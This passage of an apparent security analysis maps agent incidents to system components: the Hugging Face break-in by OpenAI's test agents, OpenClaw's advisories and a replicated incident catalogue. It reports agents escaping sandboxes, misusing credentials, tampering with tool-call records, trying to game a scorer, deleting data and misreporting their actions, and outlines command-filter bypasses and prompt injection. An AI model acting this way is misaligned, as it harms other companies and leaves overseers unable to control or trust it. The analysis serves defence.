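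Three entries in the category lists could cover this case, and they point to different faults. OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning identifies the right part of the system, but its remedies assume that somebody planted harmful content. A team could validate every new memory, and the software could still drop an instruction. Excessive agency fits better and points to the gateway, where the confirmation belongs. Rogue agents fits worst because it suggests a fault in the model. OWASP's example for that entry is the Replit agent's deletion of a production database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) traces that deletion to a database that development work shared with the live site.

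An entry in the assistant's memory had changed, but none of these labels identifies it. In this case, the repair does not reliably show where the control belonged.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Three organisations have published first-hand accounts. Hugging Face released its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI followed with a technical report in August. On the same day, the independent evaluator METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

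The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact the others. But the sandboxes all installed software from the same internal package store, Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to fetch packages. Many sandboxes also logged in to it with the same credential.

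A data-flow diagram would show the weakness in that arrangement. The sandboxes are separate boxes, but data flows from all of them to the same store, and from the store to the outside.

The agents received a set of tasks, some of them apparently impossible, and no malicious input from outsiders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck began to look for another way to pass.

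The agents found each other through Artifactory. METR understands that Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate, and that agents could leave messages with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. Agents in one sandbox therefore trusted text that agents in another had written, through a store that everybody regarded as a source of software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

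OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this, because agents had been doing similar things in training and testing since May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file | Nothing at the time |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | A team notices messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders of the later response do not learn how significant they are |
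| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an evaluation that is using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have had administrator control of Artifactory | They rebuild the service, remove the shared credential from new workloads and block the known weak points |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service and start a new message board | No containment until after an alert on 19 July |

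The repair of 5 and 6 July addressed the right component but still failed. OpenAI closed the flaws that agents had used, but the rebuilt service kept the data flows that connected the sandboxes to one another and to the internet. Within days, agents were writing messages into the names of folders instead of files and had found a different flaw that let them out of the sandboxes.

The agents used more authority at each stage. Artifactory first acted as a confused deputy, making internet requests that the sandboxes could not. Agents then found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the web, and shared them on the message board. They used these credentials to upload malicious datasets, which made Hugging Face's servers reveal the company's own credentials and later run the agents' commands.

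The harm therefore occurred in another company's data-processing system. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Separately, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July, which finally triggered the alert.

The agents gained nothing by it. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating.

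#### What the two companies repaired

Hugging Face closed the paths that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests ran. It now requires stronger sandboxes for risky code and adds network limits that a compromised service should not be able to change. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, fixed the underlying flaws, and Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. METR did not assess any of these remedies, so the account of them comes from the companies themselves.

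OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, the company improved those monitors with hindsight and tested them on the incident they had missed. In another test after the incident, the instructions and software that customers use cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Neither safeguard was running during the evaluation.

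The accounts disagree on whether tampering affected the records that monitors use. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made one tool call look like another. Agents did this by breaking out of their container and replacing part of the software that executes tool calls. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The cases METR found were small trials, and the preparations for them remained visible. Even so, a company can't rely on a record of tool calls if the agent can rewrite the component that produces it.

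#### The earliest control point

According to OpenAI's list of events, the agents first successfully connected to the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about sixteen hours before the first message appeared on the new board. A limit on Artifactory's outgoing connections would therefore have acted before any control on messages between agents.

That limit had to be outside Artifactory, because agents repeatedly took control of the service or misused it. A list of approved package sites might not have been enough, since the agents used an account on one public hosting service to store stolen data. The strictest version would copy in a fixed set of packages before the tests and allow no outgoing connections. Researchers would lose some convenience, and tests that need an unusual package would have to wait.

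In May the order was reversed. An agent left the first note two weeks before others reached the internet, and that escape relied partly on information from the message board. METR judges that agents using the board reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached. Giving each sandbox a separate package store would have removed the board and made the break-in much harder, but it might not have prevented it, because an agent working alone can still find a flaw. JFrog (2026) estimates that the whole chain used 3 million GPU hours, so OpenAI faced a great many attempts.

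Both controls belong on the shared service's connections rather than in the sandboxes, so a team that tested them separately could have passed every sandbox.

Two labels from the category lists are obvious candidates for the OpenAI incident. A team that chose "rogue agents" would look at the model's training, which OpenAI did change, but if the team stopped there, it would leave the package store as it was. "Insecure inter-agent communication" is closer, but it describes a channel that somebody built and should now secure. No one had included this channel in a diagram of the system, and the right fix was to remove it.

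The category list works well for the Hugging Face incident. Its entry on unexpected code execution describes what the malicious datasets did and leads directly to the dataset-processing software that the company repaired. Hugging Face was defending a conventional system against a familiar kind of flaw, whereas OpenAI's problem was a connection between parts that its engineers believed were separate.

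### The four traces side by side

The labels in the table are the ones an analyst would probably choose first.

| | EchoLeak | Downloads folder | Email deletion | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Demonstration | Real attack, stopped before harm; later demonstrations | Real harm, no attacker | Real harm, no human attacker |
| What entered, and where | A stranger's email, through retrieval | An instruction file, through the starting folder | A large volume of ordinary mail, through the context window | Apparently impossible tasks, then other agents' messages through a shared package store |
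| Component that trusted wrongly | Orchestrator, which mixed the email with private files | Configuration loader | Orchestrator, which relied on its own summary | Package store and the sandboxes that used it |
| Authority used | The employee's access to files | The developer's account | The user's permission to delete | A shared credential, the store's internet access, leaked and stolen credentials |
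| Where harm occurred | The display of the answer | Would have been the developer's computer | The user's inbox | Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's research cluster |
| What changed afterwards | A patch on Microsoft's servers, component undisclosed | Removal of the malicious package; the route remains open | A rule in the assistant's memory | OpenAI removed the package store and restricted networks; Hugging Face closed the dataset paths |
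| Earliest control point | Retrieval | Configuration loader | The step that condenses the context | The package store's connections to the internet and between sandboxes |
| Likely label | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Rogue agents (OpenAI); unexpected code execution (Hugging Face) |
| Does the label point to the repaired component? | Unknown | No, and nobody has repaired the loader | No, it points to the gateway, which did not change | No for OpenAI's package store; yes for Hugging Face |

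## What 470 OpenClaw advisories show by component

Four incidents are too few to show which parts of an agent system fail most often. OpenClaw offers a much larger sample because researchers reported hundreds of its flaws soon after it became popular. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers 470 security advisories (published notices of a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April 2026. It groups them by the part of the system that contains the flaw, then matches those parts to the stages of an attack.

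### OpenClaw's seven components

OpenClaw began as Clawdbot in November 2025, became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, and took its current name in late January 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues divide it into seven components, which the table compares with the email assistant.

| Component | What it does | Closest part of the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Channel system | Connects messaging platforms such as Telegram and Slack, and checks each sender against a list of approved senders | Mail service |
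| Gateway | Authenticates connections, passes messages between the other components and holds commands that await approval | Part of the tool gateway |
| Plug-ins and skills | Loads add-ons, including instructions that go into the context window | None |
| Agent runtime | Runs the loop, sends out tool calls and manages the sandbox | Orchestrator and part of the tool gateway |
| Memory and knowledge | Keeps session history and long-term notes | Memory |
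| LLM provider | Supplies the model, usually from an outside company | Model |
| Local execution | Checks commands against a policy and runs them on the user's computer | Part of the tool gateway |

OpenClaw splits the work of a tool gateway among three components, so its Gateway is not a tool gateway in the usual sense. A command for the user's computer starts in the agent runtime, passes through the Gateway and reaches local execution. Local execution checks the command against a list of approved commands and looks up whether the user has approved it before running it. Each component makes its own trust decisions.

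### Where the advisories fall

The study counts advisories for each of ten attack surfaces, the interfaces where an attacker can interact with the system. It gives one count for April and another for a smaller set from February.

| Attack surface | Advisories by April (of 470) | Share | Share in February (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | 18.4% |
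| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Container boundary (the sandbox) | 39 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Context window | 11 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Host computer, model provider and messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% | 0% |

The Gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. An attacker who controls it can reach every component that depends on it.

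Prompt injection acts in the context window, which accounts for only 11 of the 470 advisories. A team that worked only on prompt injection would leave most of the flaws unfixed. Many of the others concern ordinary software security, such as checking who is connecting or keeping file access inside a permitted folder.

However, the 2.3% figure does not measure how often attackers use prompt injection or how much harm it does. Advisories usually describe faults that developers can repair, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. OpenClaw's security policy also excludes reports of prompt injection unless the reporter shows that the attack gets past another protection, such as a login check or the sandbox. OpenClaw's public trust page, by contrast, lists prompt injection among the main risks and places nothing out of scope.

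The context-window advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues describe are mostly faults in how OpenClaw assembled the model's input. In one, OpenClaw put a Slack channel's description into the model's standing instructions. In another, it copied error-log text into the context unchanged. Some similar faults are counted under other components. For example, the Slack adapter passed outside content to the agent without cleaning it, and that advisory is counted under message channels. The 11 context-window advisories are therefore a minimum, even for routes into the context window that can be repaired.

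### Names that users can change

The study examines the causes most closely in the February set, which has 35 advisories about message channels. Thirteen concern ways to get past the list of approved senders, ten concern missing checks that a message came from the platform, and twelve concern leaks or unsafe content.

In all thirteen, OpenClaw's adapters mistakenly identified users by a name the account owner could change, although messaging platforms usually also give each account a permanent identifier. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could change their display name to match an approved user's and start giving the agent instructions. On Telegram, a stranger can claim a username that someone else has given up and gain any access granted to that name.

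The developers had accepted names on purpose, as a convenience. The Telegram adapter had an automated test to confirm that approved usernames worked, and the fix changed the test to confirm that they are rejected. According to OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the adapter now accepts only numeric identifiers, and a repair command tries to convert the names in users' old settings.

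Both repairs mainly removed code, so the correct design was available from the start. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the architecture, in which each of the 15 adapters had its own identity check. They propose one shared function that every adapter must use to get a sender's permanent identifier, and argue that it would have prevented all 13 flaws.

With a shared function, someone would still have to specify the permanent field for each platform, and an error in its common code would affect every platform. But a reviewer could check all those decisions in one place, and anyone writing a new adapter would have to specify the field.

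Later advisories support the argument. In June 2026 the same mistake appeared in the adapters for Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging service (OSV's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026)), and for Discord (OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026)). OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) added Slack in July. The Discord adapter already had one of the thirteen earlier flaws, so repairing one part of it had not removed the mistake from the rest. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) likewise describes five identity flaws across several platforms as a repeated design weakness.

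### Commands judged by their text

The second recurring cause is in the command policy. Its filter reads the text of a proposed command and decides whether it matches an approved one, which assumes that the text reveals what will run. That assumption can fail in several ways:

- The shell, the program that interprets commands, may rewrite the text before running it.
- One approved program may contain many others, so that approving it approves them all.
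- A program may accept a shortened form of an option that the filter forbids only in full.

Developers fixed one flaw of each kind in three separate changes between 22 and 24 February. The same cause led to another flaw in April. Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs* describes a case in which approved text could look safer than what the shell would run.

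Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a filter that interprets a command as the shell would. OpenClaw could instead start approved programs directly, with a fixed list of arguments and no shell. This looks safer, because any difference between the filter's interpretation and the shell's is a possible bypass. It would also replace a series of repairs to how the filter reads shell text. However, it would not deal with programs that contain other programs or with shortened options, and users could no longer chain commands together.

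The study traces both recurring causes to a "closed-world assumption", the belief that inputs come from known, cooperative sources. The sandbox had the same weakness. OpenClaw passed its settings straight to Docker, the software that runs the container, so a harmful setting could give the container access to the computer it was supposed to protect. Developers added 691 lines and removed 6 to fix this, because OpenClaw had never checked the settings.

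### Three flaws that form one path

Suwansathit and colleagues also show how three flaws, each with its own repair, could combine to give an attacker control of the user's computer:

1. OpenClaw's code for sending messages let the caller choose which Gateway address to connect to, without checking it.
2. The agent's tools had the same fault. A manipulated model could therefore make OpenClaw connect to an attacker's server, and OpenClaw sent its access token when it connected.
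3. Anyone with that token could change the list of approved commands through the real Gateway, and then run a command of their choice.

Each flaw looks less serious alone. An engineer reviewing the address would see a connection to the wrong server, and one reviewing the approval list would note that an attacker needs a valid token. A reviewer can see the attack path only by noticing that step 2 leaks the token that step 3 requires.

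The public records do not fully match this account. The study calls the flaws moderate or high in severity, but OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) rates the approval flaw 9.4 out of 10, which is critical. A team that repaired the most severe flaws first would therefore have started with this one, the last step of the path. For the leaked token, the study cites a record in which the user has to open a crafted link (OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026)). OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), rated 7.6, more closely matches the fault in the agent's tools.

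The study's conclusion that such paths resist repair one layer at a time is too strong for this path, because all its steps must succeed and repairing any one of them stops it. The conclusion holds better for the next path, because GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026) lists a shared token and a paired device as other ways to authenticate to the Gateway. In an attack tree, the wrong address would be one child of an OR node, so repairing it would leave the others open. And if each team examines only its own layer, nobody is responsible for finding the next combination.

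Suwansathit and colleagues want a single policy check on every command sent to the user's computer, whatever route the request took. The check would consider who started the request, the command and its arguments. For this to work, each component would have to pass on a verified record of the request's origin, which the email assistant's gateway also lacks.

Such a check could block an agent from changing the approval rules. It would be less effective against a thief with a valid token, whose requests would appear to come from the legitimate operator. So the developers' separate fix, which stopped anyone from changing the approval list by this route, is still necessary. A shared check can replace repeated decisions about identity and permission, but some actions should not be available through an ordinary connection.

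### Context manipulation

The study divides an attack into six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from ATT&CK. Suwansathit and colleagues add context manipulation, in which an attacker changes the text the model works from so that the model proposes the actions the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't have to run code or break an access rule at this stage.

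A policy check below the model receives only the resulting tool call. As with the email assistant's gateway, a call the user wanted can look identical to one an attacker's text caused, so the check can't detect the manipulation and can at most stop some of its harmful results.

A malicious skill called yahoofinance listed an extra program as a requirement for getting stock data and included instructions for installing it. The agent would pass these instructions on to the user, who would then run the attacker's program. OpenClaw's command policy could not block this, because the agent itself ran no command. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend controls on how skills reach users, such as review before publication and signatures that reveal tampering.

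Context manipulation is missing from ATT&CK, as the study points out, but MITRE ATLAS already covers its main techniques, prompt injection and context poisoning. Treating it as a separate stage is still useful because it leads analysts to look for a control between the arrival of malicious text and the first tool call.

One such control is to label each piece of text with its origin. OpenClaw already does this for messages between sessions. Previously, an agent in one session could send a prompt to another, and the second agent received it as though the user had typed it. OpenClaw fixed this by storing whether a message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself. Suwansathit and colleagues would extend these labels to everything in the context window, including skills and tool results, and use an instruction's origin to determine which tool calls it may cause.

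Labels can show that a stranger's email was in the context when the model proposed a lookup, but not that the email caused the proposal. OpenClaw could restrict every call made after untrusted text enters the context, but this would also prevent much legitimate work. CaMeL avoids this problem by using a fixed plan.

The study gives no count of advisories by stage. Its grid marks the stages at which each surface could be exploited. Messages between agents are marked at all six stages based on a single advisory, so that part of the grid is a forecast.

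### What the counts measure

Advisories count flaws that somebody found and the project published, not attacks or harm. The yahoofinance skill, a real attempt to infect users' computers, reached the project as an ordinary bug report. As OSV's Slack entry explains, the project also trusts installed plug-ins unless they get past a separate safeguard, so a plug-in that only abuses that trust may never produce an advisory. The 6.0% share for plug-ins and skills therefore probably understates their danger.

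The number of exposed installations also matters, because a single flaw present in all of them could do more damage than twenty flaws in a rarely used adapter. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of AI agents that uses OpenClaw as a case study, cites reports of about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. More than 15,000 of them were open to known attacks that run code remotely.

The counts also depend on where researchers look for flaws. The command policy had the largest share of advisories in February and fell to third by April, although its count rose from 46 to 77. A ranking that changes this much in two months is weak evidence about where the next serious flaw will be.

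The structure of the code also affects the totals. One mistake repeated across adapters produced 13 advisories, but the same mistake in a shared identity function might have produced only one. Counting the 13 as one flaw would reduce the February total for message channels from 35 to 23. The study attributes the high channel count partly to "a single recurring root cause", but that cause accounts for only 37% of the February channel advisories, and there is no similar breakdown for the 84 added by April.

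Several other detailed counts come from February, including 40 for the Gateway, 57 for tools and the sandbox together, and 7 for plug-ins and skills. They appear beside totals from April, so combining the two gives the wrong proportions.

Another analyst could draw the boundaries differently. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) divides OpenClaw into four layers: access, routing, business and storage. Its business layer includes reasoning, context management and tool execution, so the small number for the context window would become part of a much larger total. Even within the study by Suwansathit and colleagues, the definitions of the plug-in surface and the context window overlap, because both include skill files.

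All of this evidence comes from one unusual codebase. The email assistant has a single message channel, so it could not repeat an identity mistake fifteen times. OpenClaw has also changed. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the August version stores sessions in a database and has a rebuilt browser app.

The causes of these flaws may persist longer than their proportions across components. The security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw with AI tools and human reviewers, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the results. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. The recurring problems included permissions that got lost between the steps of a request, several internal names for the same thing, and checks that did not match the action that followed. These problems closely resemble the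 study's findings, but they are not evidence about agents built by other developers.

### Whether weakness classes would have hidden the causes

The source-code audit by Zhang and colleagues allows a partial comparison, because it draws on advisories from the same project up to 15 May. Its 446 advisories fall into 84 classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of software weakness types. The largest class is authorisation bypass, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (escaping a permitted folder) with 31 and command injection with 30. A developer could learn from this list that OpenClaw often fails to enforce permissions, but not that its adapters trusted names that could be changed.

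The records for those names also show how flaws with the same cause can get different labels. GitHub labels the Nextcloud Talk flaw as spoofing, according to GCVE's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026) lists it as incorrect authorisation. A Google Chat flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-35617* (2026) involves the changeable name of a group space instead of a person's.

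| Platform | Severity | Class or description in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Nextcloud Talk | Critical | Spoofing, or incorrect authorisation |
| Slack | High | Spoofing |
| Discord | High | Privilege escalation |
| Telegram | Moderate | Improper access control and spoofing |
| Google Chat spaces | Low | Authorisation bypass |

Someone who read every advisory labelled "spoofing" would have noticed the pattern on at least three platforms, so sorting by class only partly obscures it. Sorting by severity would have obscured it more.

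Classes are less helpful for the command filter. VulnCheck's *Allowlist Bypass via Shell Line-Continuation Command Substitution in system.run* labels one of the filter's flaws as command injection. That class also covers programs that carelessly build a command from outside text, which are usually fixed by cleaning the text or passing it separately. Fixing OpenClaw's filter means no longer using a command's text to decide whether to allow it.

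Analysts who start from categories can still find how flaws combine. *ASTELD* sorts OpenClaw's vulnerabilities into six categories and then identifies four attack chains that cross them. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and assigned 521 CWE labels. Access problems made up 35.3% of the labels, data exposure 18.4% and injection 16.7%.

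That injection share is about seven times the context window's share of advisories, partly because Akhond and colleagues count ordinary failures to validate input as injection. They also used different sources, and the Reddit posts emphasised prompt injection more than the GitHub issues did. They found that the labels did not fully explain why the weaknesses were dangerous in an agent, so they added six mechanisms that describe how flaws interact across tools, memory and permissions. They started from classes and needed a second analysis to reach much the same trust boundaries as Suwansathit and colleagues.

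Sorting by component can also separate flaws that share a cause. The command filter approves one text but the shell runs another, and some of OpenClaw's file tools check a path before following a link that leads elsewhere. In both cases the software checks one thing and acts on another, but the study files them under different surfaces. Sorting by class would group some of these flaws, and the set used by Zhang and colleagues includes ten advisories labelled as a change between check and use. Since most advisories in the set already have a class label and a list of repaired files, an analyst can sort them both ways with little extra work.

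## What a catalogue of 199 agent incidents shows

The OpenClaw advisories record flaws, whether or not they caused harm. A catalogue of incidents starts from reported events, so it gives better evidence of how harm happens. Wang and colleagues, who traced the deletion of a company's data by Replit's coding agent to a shared database, compiled such a catalogue for their November 2026 study. They then rebuilt many of the incidents with a framework called ROGUE-AI to test whether each reported cause could have produced the harm.

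### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

Language-model agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account or a security advisory. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the records of two contradicted their sources. In one of these, news outlets blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

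That left 244 verified incidents. The catalogue includes only those in which an action the agent chose caused the harm and which could be reproduced without training a model. It excludes failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which the agent's owner intended the harm. Of the 199 that remained, 72 did harm in the wild, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 came from vendors' evaluations of their own models, and 10 were attack campaigns from threat reports.

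Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases in the wild. Of those 72 cases, 62 involved no attacker. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code removed the live servers of the online community DataTalks.Club, and an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent far too much money because the amount was in the wrong unit.

This contrast does not mean that attackers pose little risk. People notice a deleted database quickly, but they may miss a stolen customer record because the original is still there. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 cases, while data disclosure accounted for only 10. The selection rules also exclude some attackers, because criminals who run their own agents count as malicious owners and the ten campaigns are not among the 72 cases. Adding all ten would still leave 62 of 82 cases without an attacker. The labels are fairly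 stable, since another model that relabelled the 72 cases agreed in 66 of them on whether there was an attacker.

### Methods that begin by imagining an attacker

Schneider's attack trees start from an attacker and a motive. Nobody wanted the DataTalks.Club deletion, so a team that followed his advice strictly would never include it in a tree. MITRE ATLAS has the same limit, because each of its tactics is an attacker's goal.

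Most of these methods still work if the analyst changes the starting point. An attack tree can start from a bad outcome instead, as the email assistant's does. STRIDE's categories describe mostly hostile acts, but a development tool that can write to a live database is a tampering risk whatever triggers the write. System-Theoretic Process Analysis does not require an attacker. A team with little time could take each action the tool gateway can carry out and ask what would happen if the model proposed it for the wrong record, folder or amount.

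### The Replit deletion as an experiment

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives during a code freeze, after eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. It then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. SaaStr considers the biggest problem to be that the app's preview and live versions shared a database, which it had not realised.

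Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive promised to separate the development and live databases automatically, improve recovery and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The fix therefore limits the agent's access however the model behaves. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. SaaStr doubts that the new planning mode can enforce a code freeze.

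To test an incident report, Wang and colleagues break its claim into five parts. For Replit these are:

- the task, T: fix a broken search in a demonstration app;
- the environment, E: a software project under a code freeze;
- the hazard, H: a test suite that uses the production database;
- the action, a*: running the tests;
- the harm, h: the loss of production records.

They then build two offline copies of the environment. In the incident copy, running the tests recreates a table in the production database, which deletes the table's 1,206 records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database, and everything else, including the task, is the same. When a session ends, ordinary code checks whether the records still exist, because agents often misreport what they did.

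For a model M, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here do(H) means the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and do(¬H) means the experimenter removes it. Across all replications, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), an estimated effect of 17.7 percentage points.

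In the Replit replication, current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely, however. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 further runs, and the agents in two shipped products, Codex and Claude Code, both stopped to ask for permission in the same replication.

The rebuilt incident also differs from the original. SaaStr describes an agent that ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, and does not mention a test suite. The experiment supports SaaStr's view that a shared database is dangerous, but it does not show what led the original agent to delete the records.

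### What the replications found

The study built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The control rate is low partly by design. Before testing any model, the researchers run a script that behaves as recklessly as possible, and a control passes only if even this script can't cause the harm. A rate near zero therefore mostly confirms that the controls work. The 18% to 33% is more informative because it measures how often a current model fails to avoid a hazard that someone has already reported.

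Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, a figure that covers much more than the five current models.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five current models caused harm in the original build | 57 |
| Only an older or weaker model caused harm in the same build | 23 |
| A model caused harm after the researchers revised the build | 16 |
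| No model caused harm | 12 |

The first three rows account for 96 of the 108 replications (89%), and the first row alone accounts for 57 (53%). Only 32 of those 57 passed the study's statistical test for a difference from the control.

Some revisions point to a component the original report left out. Eleven replications lacked a detail of the product, and eight reproduced the harm once the researchers supplied it. In four prompt-injection attacks, the missing detail was that the product automatically displays images in the agent's reply, which is how EchoLeak sent data out. EchoLeak's own replication still failed because the model in the later tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised the injected request as an attack and refused.

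Differences between individual replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. Two incidents with the same root cause can therefore turn out very differently. The comparison somewhat favours individual replications, since 108 small groups will always fit the data more closely than nine large ones, but a team that knew only the root cause would still know little about how likely its own system was to fail.

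### The first step of the Hugging Face break-in

Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that let agents out of their sandboxes, so they tested only the agents' earlier decision to ask other agents for help. Each run had 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers, and half of them could not finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. One line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, which the agents were neither told to use nor forbidden from using.

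Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for one, the first within about a minute. In the control, the configuration line listed a read-only service instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

In another run, a rule forbade messages to other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. This suggests that an instruction is a poor substitute for removing the channel. It doesn't show that the rule made matters worse, because this run also included a sentence about scoring that the first one lacked.

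No agent passed a key to another, because none of the agents that held other agents' keys opened the board. The experiment was also easier than the real event in one respect, because its agents received a ready-made message board, whereas OpenAI's agents had to turn a package store into one.

### Which defences held

The researchers added defences to 62 of the replications, taking them from the incident reports or the vendors' repairs. For 25 they also wrote an adaptive variant, in which the same harmful action takes a different form to get past the defence. The totals below combine the results for the five models.

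| Defence | Where it acts | Sessions with harm | With the adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | Mostly the context window | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, narrower credentials and spending caps | Tool gateway and credential store | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | Orchestrator and tool gateway | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
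| Confirmation by the user | Human approver | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so they are not a strict ranking. Still, the jump from 4% to 28% is large, and it comes mostly from checks that match the text or form of an action. One check blocked the pages that a website's rules listed as off limits, but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same data from a page not on the list. Another scanned outgoing messages for account balances, but not their attachments. OpenClaw's command filter had the same weakness.

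Matching can work if the software compares the right thing. In one replication, a tool's author changed its description after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description that the software checked at every call.

Confirmation looks perfect partly because the "user" was a program that approved only what the task had asked for, so the test left out the mistakes a tired or careless person might make. Confirmation could also interfere with the task. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without. The evidence for data-flow tracking is stronger, because it held up well against the adaptive variants. It also records whose text led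 to a tool call, which the email assistant's gateway does not do.

As a further defence, Wang and colleagues propose following each tool result with a warning that states the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit case, the warning is that the tests will drop the production database. They tried this on replications in which a model had caused harm 85% to 98% of the time. The warning cut the rate to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other four models. Repeating the user's rule instead left the rate at 67% to 80%, and an unrelated note of the same length barely reduced it.

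Somebody has to know about a hazard to write the warning, and a team that knows about it can sometimes remove it instead. If a team knows its tests will drop the live database, for example, it can give the tests a different database. Warnings are more useful for hazards that nobody can remove. Even then, they are only text in the context window, and some models ignore them. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead even though the last tool result before the harmful step contained a warning.

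### The nine root causes by component

Each incident in the catalogue has one of nine root causes, which mostly describe what the agent did wrong. The table adds one interpretation of where in the system each failure could occur. The third column gives the range of harm rates across the five models.

| Root cause | Incidents | Harm rate | What trusted too much | Where a control could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
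| Untrusted instruction | 82 | 0–28% | Orchestrator, which mixes outside text with instructions | Tool gateway, if it knows whose text led to the call |
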